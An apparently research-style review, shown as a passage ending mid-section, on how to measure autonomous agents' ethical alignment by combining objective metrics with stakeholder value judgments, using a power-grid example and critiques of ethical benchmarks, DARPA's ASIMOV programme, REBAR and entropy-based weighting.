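# Measuring the ethical alignment of autonomous agents by combining stakeholder judgments with objective metrics

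## The task and a worked example

An autonomous agent's ethical alignment is the degree to which its outcomes agree with the value judgments of a specified person or group. Autonomous agents now help to distribute electricity, route traffic and fight fires, and engineers can score much of what these agents do by cost, speed or damage. A good score on these measures doesn't show whether the people affected would find the result acceptable. *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems*, from MIT News, describes a typical concern, a power plan that keeps costs low and voltages stable but leaves poorer neighbourhoods more exposed to outages than richer ones. To catch such cases, an evaluator needs both measurements of what the agent did and people's judgments about what matters.

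An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions, or issues decisions that others carry out, without a person approving each one. Examples include a firefighting drone and software that decides where a utility should install batteries, even though human crews install them. The system does not need to have a mind. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, take a similarly modest view of agency in general, calling something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. A robot can therefore be an agent while it is working and no longer be one when it is scrapped.

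An objective metric is a quantity computed from what the agent did, such as cost or the share of households served. "Objective" means only that two people who run the same calculation on the same records get the same number. A value judgment is a person's verdict that one outcome is better or more acceptable than another. A metric's name can blur this distinction. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method for choosing test scenarios, uses a power-grid metric called "fairness", which measures how uniform the voltage is across the network's connection points. The metric is objective, but whether a grid with uniform voltages is fair is a value judgment, and someone who cares mainly about which districts lose power first could reasonably say it isn't.

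### Whose values

The definition of ethical alignment refers to a *stated* person or group, but much of the literature is less precise. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of alignment varied widely and were sometimes missing. It also found that researchers used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. The review treats values as the most general of the three, goals as values applied to a particular setting, and preferences as priorities between options. The judgments that an evaluator collects are mostly preferences in this sense, so the evaluator has to infer the values behind them.

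A stakeholder is a person or group that the agent's decisions affect, or that is answerable for those decisions. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) uses "stakeholders" only for those affected. He calls the people who build, run, regulate or profit from a system its "shareholders", and warns that the most serious misalignments arise where the two groups are distinct. The wider definition suits measurement because a grid operator has value judgments to collect, just as a household does. But it hides a difference in power, since the operator can switch the agent off and the household usually cannot.

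Most plans worth arguing about are better on one metric and worse on another, and people differ on how much of one is worth how much of the other. Alignment must therefore always be with someone. LaCroix uses the economists' word "principal" for the party that delegates a task, extends it to those the task affects, and concludes that a system can be well aligned with one principal and misaligned with another at the same time.

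LaCroix argues that the values of humanity as a whole are not a usable target for alignment. The more people one includes, the fewer specific preferences they all share, until almost none are left. The values everyone does endorse, such as justice or welfare, are too abstract to determine where an agent should put a battery. This is a strong argument against a universal list of specific preferences, but some cases are still easy, since hardly anybody wants a plan that costs more, reaches fewer homes and fails more often.

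Korinek and Balwit propose a more workable version of the same goal. They distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals regardless of side effects on others, from social alignment, which takes into account the welfare of everyone the system affects. In one of their examples, a recommendation model built to maximise engagement on a social network succeeds but sharply increases political polarisation, and the developer carries on anyway, so the model is directly aligned but socially misaligned. Social alignment still requires somebody to choose a rule for turning many people's welfare into one ranking. Korinek and Balwit regard the ideal form as unattainable in practice and settle for a partial ordering, in which society ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others open.

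None of this implies that all stakeholders are equally right. An agent that agreed perfectly with a stakeholder whose values are indefensible would still have high measured alignment with that stakeholder. Parashar and colleagues explicitly take the ethical criterion as given and do not comment on whether it is correct. The evaluator can still name the stakeholder before the test, since otherwise almost any behaviour will turn out to be aligned with somebody.

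### Two maps

Write *x* for a scenario, meaning one setting of the conditions under which the evaluator tests the agent. Running the test produces a list of metrics, *y*. A stakeholder's judgment then assigns *y* a value, which is a single number. The evaluator therefore has two maps to learn:

- from *x* to *y*: what happens in this scenario;
- from *y* to value: how good this stakeholder finds what happened.

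If *f* is the first map and *u* the second, the quantity of interest is *u*(*f*(*x*)). *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) set up the problem in this form for slow and costly experiments such as vehicle design and the testing of internet products. Parashar and colleagues applied the same structure to ethical testing.

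In their grid study, which uses a standard test network with 30 connection points, *x* consists of 40 numbers. Twenty are yes-or-no entries for whether a location gets equipment such as solar inverters or batteries, and 20 are limits on reactive power, the component of alternating current that supports voltage. The metrics *y* are four numbers, for voltage uniformity, cost, coverage of underserved areas and resilience, and the value is one number. Because *x* describes the deployment itself in this study, a high value shows that a good plan exists on that network, but not that the agent would propose it.

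The first map comes from a simulator, which solves the power-flow equations and returns the voltages used to calculate the metrics. Simulation can be slow and its results noisy, but the metrics have correct values that it can estimate. For the second map, no one has a set of correct acceptability scores to check predictions against. Stakeholders can rarely supply the formula themselves, since decision-makers are often unable to write down a complete trade-off between outcomes, as Lin and colleagues note. Both teams therefore rely on elicitation, which is any procedure for getting value judgments from people in a form that can be analysed. They use pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two outcomes and says which is better.

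One could skip the middle step and learn a single map directly from *x* to value. One reason to use two maps is that people can compare costs and coverage much more easily than two lists of 40 engineering settings. Another is that the first map depends on the agent and its surroundings and only the second depends on the stakeholder, so an evaluator who moves to a new stakeholder has to relearn only the second. Parashar and colleagues found that a direct model beat random testing on a 5-point network but failed on the 30-point one, where their two-map method succeeded. However, their method also chose its test scenarios differently, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of using two maps.

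Because of the split, value now depends only on *y*, so two plans with identical metrics must receive identical values. Suppose two plans each give backup power to 54% of underserved households, but one of them reaches the homes where people depend on medical equipment. If no metric records that difference, the second map cannot reflect it, however many questions stakeholders answer. Parashar and colleagues therefore assume that the full list of metrics is known in advance. They also assume that the agent's way of deciding stays fixed during testing, and that stakeholders answer honestly from preferences that do not change. An evaluator in the field has to check each of these assumptions.

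The second map is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Not every set of preferences has one. Korinek and Balwit list the usual conditions. The preferences must be complete, meaning the stakeholder can compare any two outcomes or call them equally good. They must be transitive, so that someone who prefers *P* to *Q* and *Q* to *R* also prefers *P* to *R*. They must also be continuous, which roughly means that a tiny change in an outcome never overturns a clear preference. A stakeholder who always puts coverage first, and looks at cost only to break exact ties, violates continuity. Her ranking is clear, but no utility function can reproduce it if cost and coverage vary smoothly.

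Sensible-looking instructions can also break transitivity. Under the criterion that Parashar and colleagues wrote for their main grid test, the plan with better coverage of underserved areas wins, unless the two coverage scores are within 0.5 of each other, in which case the cheaper plan wins. Suppose three plans have coverage scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and each is more expensive than the last. The first beats the second on cost, and the second beats the third on cost, but the third beats the first on coverage. Giving each plan a single score cannot reproduce this cycle, so the study's formula for this stakeholder's preferences, coverage minus half of cost, only approximates the written rule. A utility function fitted to real answers may also be an approximation.

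### The grid example

The following example, including its numbers and people, is invented and far smaller than a real case. An agent proposes plans for adding backup power to a city's grid. For each plan, a simulator calculates the cost, the share of underserved households that would get backup power, and the share of simulated faults that the grid would survive.

| Plan | Cost (million dollars) | Underserved households with backup power | Simulated faults survived | Cost score | Coverage score |
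|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30% | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| B | 35 | 54% | 88% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 50 | 90% | 80% | 0 | 1 |

Each plan is one *x*, and its three measured columns are its *y*. The last two columns rescale cost and coverage so that the best of the three plans scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Plan B costs 15 million less than the most expensive plan, out of a range of 30 million, so its cost score is 15/30 = 0.5. Its coverage is 24 percentage points above the lowest, out of a range of 60, so its coverage score is 24/60 = 0.4. The short form (cost score, coverage score) is (1, 0) for A, (0.5, 0.4) for B and (0, 1) for C. The fault figures stay as percentages and are not part of either score.

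Rescaling of this kind is routine in multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for choosing between options when objectives conflict. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) warns that a score of 0 means only that an option is the lowest of those compared. Plan A, for example, has a coverage score of 0 but still gives backup power to 30% of underserved households. The scores also depend on which plans are compared. If the agent added a fourth plan costing 80 million dollars, the cost score of C would rise from 0 to 0.5 although C itself had not changed. An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, independently of the plans.

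Two stakeholders judge the plans. A community advocate gives coverage a weight of 0.8 and cost a weight of 0.2, and a grid operator does the reverse. A weight is how much a metric counts relative to the others in a combined score, and it is meaningful only together with the metric's scale. For the advocate, raising coverage from 30% to 90% matters four times as much as cutting the cost from $50 million to $20 million, while for the operator it matters a quarter as much.

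The example follows Parashar and colleagues in treating cost as one metric among several, because the advocate and the operator disagree about how much money extra coverage is worth. The Government Analysis Function would object to this. Its guide puts cost in a separate analysis rather than in the weighted score, partly so that the results fit with ordinary cost-benefit work.

If each stakeholder ranks the plans by adding up the weighted scores, the advocate's order is C, B, A and the operator's is A, B, C. An agent that recommends A is then well aligned with the operator and badly aligned with the advocate, even though the grid and metrics are the same for both. The weights are given in this invented example, but a real evaluator would have to work them out from people's answers. Parashar and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran their own study for two stakeholders. The best scenario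 for the one who cared about underserved areas had high coverage and high cost, and the best for the one who cared about cost was low on both. The project's web guide, *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, describes a similar split between a community advocate, a grid engineer and a budget office.

The evaluator first decides whether the metrics can settle the matter without value judgments. If they cannot, the evaluator chooses whom to ask and how, models each stakeholder's answers and checks the model, combines the result with the metrics, and then addresses disagreement between stakeholders. The evaluator next chooses test scenarios, decides whether a language model may answer in a stakeholder's place, and monitors the running agent for bias. Only after these steps can the evaluator judge how much the finished measurement establishes.

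## Deciding whether measurement alone is enough

Collecting value judgments takes time, and people's answers can be inconsistent. An evaluator could avoid these problems with a fixed ethical metric, a single calculation that rates an agent's behaviour the same way no matter who runs it or who has to live with the results. AI researchers usually test systems with a benchmark, a set of test cases and a rule for scoring performance on them. Benchmarks suit tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, where people can check the answers. Some philosophers think no benchmark for ethics is possible, but the US military has hired seven teams to try to build one for autonomous weapons.

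### The case against an ethical benchmark

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build an ethical benchmark, and they conclude the same in the 2025 journal version. To score an image classifier, a tester compares its labels with the correct ones, known as the ground truth. An ethical benchmark would need a list of morally correct decisions. They argue that anyone who writes such a list assumes that moral claims are true or false regardless of what people think (moral realism) and that we can find out which ones are true.

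Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Emotivists think that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude, so it cannot be correct or incorrect. Error theorists think that people who say it are trying to state a fact but fail, because there are no objective values. LaCroix and Luccioni do not take sides. They object that researchers who call a system ethical because of its score have assumed moral realism without noticing. A company could then advertise the score and win unwarranted trust in its product.

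Many of the proposed test cases are moral dilemmas, and LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects that this misunderstands what dilemmas are for. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 in a discussion of abortion. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a switch, diverting it towards one person. In another, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a footbridge into its path. A utilitarian who counts lives would act in both cases. A follower of Kant would refuse to push, because pushing uses a person as a mere means. Most people say they would pull the switch but not push. Philosophers find the pair useful because it exposes this conflict, and they designed it without a right answer.

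In practice the answer key comes from a survey, such as the Moral Machine's online questions about unavoidable car accidents. LaCroix points out that survey data then stand in for moral facts. The data show what people would like a car to do, but a further argument is needed to establish what it ought to do.

The objection to dilemmas is convincing but narrow, since an evaluator can drop them and keep the cases with obvious answers. But once every competent agent passes the obvious cases, they no longer distinguish between agents. It would be useful to know that a grid agent never proposes a plan that is worse than another in every respect, but this would not show whether the agent's trade-offs are acceptable to poorer neighbourhoods. An evaluator could still use dilemmas, without scoring the answers, to find out which aim an agent favours when two conflict, and let others decide whether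 they approve.

The argument from metaethics is broader, but I don't think it shows that ethical measurement is impossible.

A measurement needs a standard, but the standard does not have to consist of objective moral truths. LaCroix and Luccioni consider a similar argument, that a benchmark might have a ground truth about morality even if there are no moral facts. The argument compares this to a vision system, which can learn to distinguish pictures of unicorns from pictures of horses even though unicorns do not exist. They answer that the pictures are real and people agree about what they show, whereas without moral facts the only accurate data would be about preferences, values or conventions. They accept that someone could benchmark agreement with social conventions, and object only to presenting the result as a measure of ethics.

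This concession gives an evaluator most of what she needs. A realist, an emotivist and an error theorist can all accept that an agent follows the conventions of a named group. The argument rules out the unqualified claim that the agent is ethical.

If moral realism is true, there is a correct answer to how much the city should pay for extra coverage, but there is no agreed way to find it, and moral philosophers still disagree about easier questions. On some realist views, the evaluator would have to consult people anyway. If utilitarianism were correct, and welfare consisted of getting what one prefers, she would need to know what the residents prefer. LaCroix and Luccioni's further point that even a proven utilitarianism would leave open whose utility counts adds little, since most utilitarians would answer that everyone's does.

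Their main argument against the realist is the "long tail" of rare situations. An agent can face a practically unlimited number of situations, and no set of test cases includes them all. An agent acting in the world can hurt someone when it meets an unfamiliar situation, whereas a chess program can only lose a game. They conclude that an ethical benchmark is impossible even if ethics has a ground truth. But the same reasoning would count against crash tests, which are informative even though they don't cover every collision. The long tail limits what an evaluator can conclude from a pass, so she has to state which conditions she tested and claim nothing about the rest.

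In the 2022 version of their paper, LaCroix and Luccioni recommend that researchers report that a model M aligns with a set of values V in a context C. Ethical alignment with a stated stakeholder is a claim of this form. Their argument therefore supports requiring evaluators to say whose values they measured and in what context, which is a weaker conclusion than the impossibility they argue for.

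### Whether the number tracks the concept

An evaluator who has named the values can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement reflects the concept it is named after. For example, an engineer could calculate the power-grid study's voltage-based "fairness" metric perfectly and still learn very little about fairness.

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, checked the construct validity of ETHICS, a widely cited set of questions for testing language models. ETHICS has separate categories for three approaches to morality: utilitarianism, deontology (which centres on duties) and virtue ethics (which centres on character). The two philosophers relabelled 100 random items from each category. In the utilitarianism category, where each item asks which of two situations is more pleasant, they disagreed with the original crowdworkers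 on 19% of the pairs. They could not answer another 17% of the utilitarianism items and 8% of the deontology items without more context. A model could answer 18% of the deontology items just by knowing what is physically impossible, so those items did not test ethics.

They also found that the categories do not match the theories. The deontology questions test whether a model can follow rules, but some utilitarians also believe in following rules, which they choose for their consequences. The utilitarianism questions are about pleasantness, but among utilitarians, only hedonists think pleasantness is all that matters.

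The samples were small. With 100 items, a disagreement rate of 19% is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 28%. Training in philosophy does not obviously make someone a better judge of what is pleasant, so the 19% is better evidence that the labels are unreliable than that the philosophers' labels are right. The mismatch between categories and theories is a more serious problem, because a larger sample or more careful labelling would not fix it.

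Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin cite a review of more than 1,200 psychology papers which found that researchers had learned much more about how people think about morality than about how they behave. A language model that answers moral questions well may likewise act badly as an autonomous agent. The grid evaluator avoids this problem by scoring outcomes, but she still has to choose which outcomes to score. In an earlier paper, *Making intelligence*, the same two philosophers compare machine-learning benchmarks with IQ tests. They argue that the designers of both set standards for good performance, and that many scholars of human intelligence have long recognised such standards as value-laden.

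An evaluator can partly check a metric's validity by testing it on agents with known faults, since a good metric should give them low scores. But someone must first have judged these to be faults. The evaluator therefore needs at least a few value judgments to check an ethical metric, even if she plans to rely on the metric alone afterwards.

### Clear wrongs

None of these arguments rules out metrics for clear wrongs such as breaking the law. A law exists whether or not moral realism is true, and courts can settle what it means. If the law bars a drone from flying over a hospital, the evaluator can tell from its flight record whether it did, without surveying anyone.

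Suppose the regulator in the grid example requires every plan to survive at least 85% of simulated faults. The evaluator can then reject Plan C, which survives only 80%. Plans A and B both pass, and the rule gives no way to choose between Plan A, which is cheaper, and Plan B, which reaches more underserved households. The 85% limit is also a value judgment, since Plan C would have passed with a limit of 80%. The evaluator can reasonably adopt that judgment because the regulator has the authority to make it and is accountable for it.

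Some legal rules are harder to apply. The laws of war, for example, forbid excessive force, and deciding what counts as excessive means weighing harm to civilians against a military aim. So measurement alone is enough when someone with authority has set a standard, people can apply it without much interpretation, and the only question is whether the agent met it.

### ASIMOV and readiness levels

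In January 2024 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for a programme to measure how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready an autonomous system is to carry it out (*Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program*, 2024). The programme builds benchmarks rather than weapons, but DARPA chose autonomous weapons as the subject because it regards them as the hardest case.

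DARPA wanted a scale of "autonomy readiness levels" modelled on technology readiness levels, which date from the 1970s and which engineers use to describe how mature a technology is. The new scale was to be organised around the Defense Department's five principles for AI, under which a system should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governable means, among other things, that people can switch the system off if it misbehaves.

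ASIMOV largely meets LaCroix and Luccioni's demand to name the values and the context. Its standard is "military operational values", which DARPA defines as the principles, standards or qualities that guide military personnel during operations. The call for proposals limits these to doctrine, humanitarian law, rules of engagement and ethical standards that can be listed, and emphasises the commander's intent. A high score would therefore show alignment with a military and its legal obligations, and civilians near the target might judge the same behaviour differently. DARPA planned an advisory group on ethical, legal and societal implications to bring in other views.

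When DARPA announced seven contracts in December 2024, the programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible" (DARPA, 2024). He called the work "wildly aspirational" and said the programme might not achieve all its goals, though he expected it to help the field agree on better questions.

DARPA's criteria for success leave out construct validity. Coverage is the share of test missions that a benchmark can score, with a target of 80% in the first phase and 95% in the second. Repeatability is how often the score stays the same when a mission changes slightly, with targets of 68% and 95%. Compactness is how far a team can cut the number of inputs without losing much coverage or repeatability. Going by DARPA's worked examples, a benchmark that gave every weapon the same score on every mission would have perfect coverage and repeatability and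 need hardly any inputs. The advisory group also reviews how the tested systems behave, which could expose a useless benchmark, but that review depends on human judgment.

One of the funded teams includes the roboticist Ronald Arkin and engineers from Lockheed Martin. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose a readiness level with two parts for each of the five principles. An integer represents legal compliance. Zero means that the proposed use is illegal, 1 is a minimum that a military lawyer defines, and higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that minimum. Optional letters then represent ethical capabilities beyond the law:

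- A: the system deliberately tries to reduce civilian harm, even at some cost to itself or the mission;
- B: it acts in ways that enhance military honour;
- C: it provides assurance about whether the war itself is just;
- D: it can reason about context to help soldiers with difficult choices.

The team would find the level by combining the mission's difficulty, the weapon's capabilities and its behaviour in simulation. They score difficulty and capability before the simulation starts. In one of their test missions, an armed drone has to find an enemy convoy in an area where it is allowed to attack, with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south.

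Keeping the letters separate from the integer is useful because no amount of honour can make up for an illegal attack, but it also means that the scale cannot rank every pair of systems. A system at level 3 has a better legal score than one at level 1A, but only the second has shown that it tries to spare civilians, and there may be no common unit for comparing the two (philosophers call such values incommensurable). Someone also has to decide what counts as an improvement on the legal minimum. In the convoy mission, the lawyer's minimum already depends on judging how much danger to the hospital is excessive.

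### REBAR

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a working benchmark from another DARPA-funded team. The benchmark breaks the five principles into 43 key attributes, such as detecting objects. It then breaks the attributes into 121 behaviours, and the behaviours into 135 observables, which a computer can check in a simulation log. An observable can count towards several behaviours, and a behaviour towards several attributes.

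The user describes a mission in ordinary language, and a language model turns the description into settings for a simulator. Software then generates many variations, for example with different weather or more bystanders. The agent carries out the mission in each variation, and the benchmark marks each observable as pass or fail. For vehicle detection, a drone passes if it recognises the vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that show it.

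Each observable also has an ethical difficulty from 0 to 100, which depends only on the settings. For example, the difficulty of detecting vehicles depends on the time of day, rain, fog and altitude. A table converts each factor to a value on the common scale, and the lowest value becomes the difficulty. If the rain level converts to 20 and every other factor converts to a higher value, the difficulty is 20. This rule is meant to ensure that a success certifies an agent only for the easiest condition it faced.

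This protects against inflated scores, but it makes failures harder to interpret. By the same table, a flight at 6,000 metres in very heavy rain and poor light has a difficulty score of just 10 if there is no fog. An agent that fails at a low difficulty score may therefore have failed under hard conditions.

It is also debatable whether fog makes a mission *ethically* difficult. Fog makes vehicles harder to see, so a drone may hit the wrong target, but DARPA said it wanted to measure how weapons reason about ethical situations more than how well they detect objects. REBAR partly addresses this by letting testers vary the number of bystanders and replace the drone's camera system with perfect information about the scene, which separates vision errors from reasoning errors.

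The scoring then moves up from the observables. A behaviour's score is the lowest score among the observables that the agent passed, and an attribute's score is the lowest among its behaviours. Failed observables drop out of this calculation and lower a separate confidence ratio, which is the share of observables that the agent passed. Diller and colleagues illustrate the rule with two runs:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
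|---|---|---|
| Observable 1, difficulty 30 | pass | fail |
| Observable 2, difficulty 80 | pass | pass |
| Behaviour 1 (observables 1 and 2) | 30 | 80 |
| Observable 3, difficulty 50 | pass | pass |
| Behaviour 2 (observable 3) | 50 | 50 |
| Attribute score | 30 | 50 |
| Confidence | 3/3 = 100% | 2/3 = 67% |

The agent did worse in the second run because it failed the easiest observable, yet its score rose from 30 to 50. Its average over both runs is 40, with 83% confidence. If it had passed every observable in both runs, it would have scored 30 with 100% confidence. If it had passed only observable 2, it would have scored 80 with 33% confidence.

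Diller and colleagues chose this approach to track successes and failures separately. A reader who looks at both the score and the confidence can see what happened, but the score alone is misleading. Their confidence calculation is also inconsistent. Their example counts observables, which gives 2/3, but their written formula counts the items directly below the attribute. Both behaviours still have a score in the second run, so the formula would give 2/2, and the attribute's confidence would not reflect the failure.

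Diller and colleagues tested a simulated quadrotor drone that searches for military targets, such as a mobile radar, and reports them. Across 215 combinations of settings, the drone was good at recognising objects, telling civilians from enemies and completing its mission. But confidence was low for one attribute, holding back from marking targets near bystanders, even at low difficulties. They conclude that nobody should deploy the drone where civilians are likely to be present.

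This result is useful because a measure of mission success alone would have missed it. It also offers some evidence of construct validity. The conditions they list for engaging a target concern how confidently and consistently the drone has recognised it, and none mentions bystanders, so the drone should do badly on this attribute, and it did. However, they tested only one agent, and a comparison with a drone designed to avoid bystanders would have been stronger evidence.

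REBAR has no explicit weights, but value judgments still enter it in several places. Someone chose the 135 observables and decided how close to a bystander is too close. The confidence ratio counts every observable equally, so failing to recognise a parked truck lowers it as much as marking a target beside a child. Users can also adjust the difficulty tables, so two organisations could give the same drone different scores. Someone also has to decide whether a score of 50 with 67% confidence is better than a score of 30 with 100%. For a weapon operating near civilians, most people would probably prefer the second agent, which passed everything.

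### Weights from simulation

The University of New South Wales also works on ASIMOV, under a contract it shares with Arizona State University, according to *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, New South Wales researchers Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) propose a way to calculate weights without asking anyone during testing. They point out that a simulator may run through far more situations than a commander could judge one by one. People would design the metrics beforehand and choose among the best options afterwards. In between, the computer would set the weights using each metric's variance, which measures how widely its values spread across simulated situations.

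Their stated aim is to give a metric a low weight if its variance is similar for all courses of action, since they reason that such a metric does little to distinguish one course from another. For example, risk to troops should count for less if it varies just as much in simple situations as in ethically complex ones.

The first of their three formulas works as follows. For each metric, take its variance under each course of action and divide by the total, so that the shares *p* add up to 1. Then calculate the entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly they are spread:

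*E* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The metric's weight is its entropy divided by the sum of all the metrics' entropies.

In an example with two courses of action and two metrics, the first metric has equal variance under both actions, so its shares are 0.5 and 0.5 and its entropy is 1. The second has shares of 0.9 and 0.1, so its entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469. The weights are 1/1.469 = 0.68 for the first metric and 0.469/1.469 = 0.32 for the second. The metric with equal variances gets more than twice the weight of the other, although the stated aim was to give such metrics less weight. The formula always favours these metrics because entropy is highest when the shares are equal.

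The same reversal occurs in the worked example that Akay and colleagues give, and there it affects the outcome. They compare two scenarios for using an autonomous weapon on two metrics. "Force protection" stands for the military advantage of attacking, and "proportionality" for how far ethics permits it. In place of a full simulation, they drew 1,200 random values. The average for force protection was 15 in Scenario 1 and 8 in Scenario 2, and for proportionality it was 4 and 10. Their three formulas give these results:

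| Formula | Weight of force protection | Weight of proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Distance from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Difference in entropy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

The variance shares are 0.74 and 0.26 for force protection and 0.2 and 0.8 for proportionality. Force protection has the more equal shares, so by the stated aim it should have the lower weight, but the entropy formula gives it the higher one. Replacing each entropy with 1 minus the entropy is a simple fix. The weights then become 0.38 for force protection and 0.62 for proportionality, the scores become 8.15 and 9.25, and Scenario 2 ranks first instead of Scenario 1.

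The formula based on an expert's expectations also favours Scenario 2. It compares the variance shares with those an expert predicted, and gives a metric more weight the further the simulation departs from the prediction. The weight therefore measures how surprising the results are, and civilian harm would get no weight if the expert had predicted its shares exactly.

The formula based on differences in entropy gives every metric the same weight, whatever happens in the simulation. It takes a metric's entropy and, for each other metric, subtracts (1 minus the other metric's entropy). The result is the sum of all the entropies minus a constant, so it is the same for every metric.

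Better formulas could fix these errors, but a metric's ability to distinguish between options would still not be a good substitute for its moral importance. Akay and colleagues write that if casualties are high in every military scenario, they should get less weight because their variance is low. Reducing the weight is unnecessary for choosing between options, since a metric with the same value everywhere adds the same amount to every score and cannot change the ranking. It is a serious mistake when deciding whether any option is acceptable, because casualties that are high everywhere are a reason to reject every option.

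Plans can also have similar variances but very different averages. Suppose simulated weather moves each grid plan's coverage up or down by the same five percentage points. The variance of coverage is then identical for all three plans, so under the stated aim, coverage should count for little. But Plan A reaches about 30% of underserved households and Plan C about 90%, and the community advocate cares most about that difference.

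Akay and colleagues partly acknowledge the problem, citing an earlier finding that entropy weights do not necessarily reflect importance and accepting that their own weights differ from a person's view of what matters. They answer that a decision-maker has already approved each metric and its range, and that the range reflects the metric's importance. If so, a person has made the central value judgment before the simulation starts. The formulas cannot preserve that judgment, because stretching a metric's range changes all its variances in the same proportion and leaves the shares unchanged. The final score then multiplies the importance the decision-maker chose by an unrelated number.

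They also suggest that an autonomous weapon could use the method to set its own weights and then decide whether to fire. That would remove the commander's final choice, one of the two points where their main proposal relies on human judgment.

Their practical concern is still fair, because nobody can judge every simulated situation by hand. But an evaluator can ask the advocate and the operator about a manageable number of outcomes before the simulations begin, work out each person's weights from the answers, and apply those weights to any number of runs.

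## Choosing whom to ask and how

An evaluator who seeks the weights of the advocate and the operator has already decided that these two people count, and that decision can determine the result. Plans A and B both meet the regulator's limit on faults. With the weights in the example, the operator scores Plan A at 0.80 and Plan B at 0.48, while the advocate scores them at 0.20 and 0.42. If the evaluator asks only one of them, the choice of whom to ask determines the verdict on an agent that recommends Plan A, however fair the questions are.

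### Whom to ask

The people affected by the agent have the most obvious claim to be asked. They live with the outcome and know things others don't, such as how long a medical device at home can run without power. But they also have a personal interest in the result, and a household has little reason to ask for less coverage if somebody else pays for it. The people accountable for the agent, such as the operator and the regulator, know the budget and will have to defend the decision, but they may also benefit from a cheap plan.

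Experts can judge whether a plan would work, but knowing about voltage doesn't help them judge how much coverage is worth in money. Some experts accept this limit. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which kidney specialists prioritized patients' health and preferred to leave the social side of allocating kidneys to policymakers.

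The general public pays for the grid through bills and taxes. Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016) argue in *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* that ethicists can offer guidance, but legitimate decisions also require knowing what the public considers fair. But in a random sample of the public, the majority can outweigh a minority with a lot at stake. If underserved households were a tenth of the city, a sample of 50 residents would include about five of them.

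One group's judgments cannot substitute for another's. Keswani and colleagues report that Krütli and colleagues found significant differences between the policies that ethicists, health professionals and ordinary people preferred. For the grid, the evaluator needs to ask at least the underserved households and the operator, and should keep their answers separate. Engineers are more useful for checking the metrics than for weighting them.

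Recruitment can unintentionally exclude people. Menon, Carta and colleagues, in *Improving Public Engagement with Ethical Complexities of Assistive Robots*, point out that early adopters of technology, who tend to be young, male, well educated and wealthy, are more likely to volunteer for studies about it. They cite a survey on social robots in which only 5% of respondents were over 55, although assistive robots are often meant for people who are old or frail. An online survey about power cuts has a similar flaw, because households with the least reliable electricity may find it hardest to answer.

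If a group is left out, the evaluator can also miss a metric. For example, if nobody who depends on medical equipment takes part, nobody may notice that the coverage figure gives their homes no extra weight. The evaluator should therefore consult each group before choosing the metrics and again when collecting the weights.

### What each format yields

| Format | Example for the grid | What it yields | What it costs the participant |
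|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Which is better, Plan A or Plan B? | An order, after enough answers | Seconds per question, but many questions |
| Rating | How acceptable is Plan B, from 1 to 5? | A rough strength of feeling | Very little |
| Ranking | Put these plans in order | An order without distances | Little for three plans, a lot for twenty |
| Discrete choice experiment | Choose between plans, 24 times, as all the metrics vary | A weight for each metric | Concentration over a long series |
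| Workshop | Agree on a plan, and on what would change your minds | Reasons, conditions, sometimes a compromise | A meeting, and arguing in front of others |
| Interview | Why did you choose Plan B? | Reasons, including missing metrics | Close to an hour, and having to justify oneself |

Ratings are quick, but a participant can give every item the top score. *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (2026), a study of what students think about AI that monitors their learning, used both ratings and comparisons. Participants first rated their concern about 18 statements on a five-point scale. They then saw pairs of statements, with one statement for each of six issues such as privacy or fairness, and chose the one that concerned them more. Each participant judged all 15 possible pairs, which is enough to build a ranking. Comparing all 18 statements would have taken 153 questions. But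 with only one statement per issue, the ranking of "privacy" depends on how the researchers worded that statement.

### The Moral Machine and the missing option

The best-known use of pairwise comparison is the Moral Machine, the website about unavoidable car accidents, which opened in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) showed each visitor 13 accidents and asked which of two outcomes they preferred. In one accident, a self-driving car can stay on course and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers, one of them a boy. The researchers varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, gender, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally.

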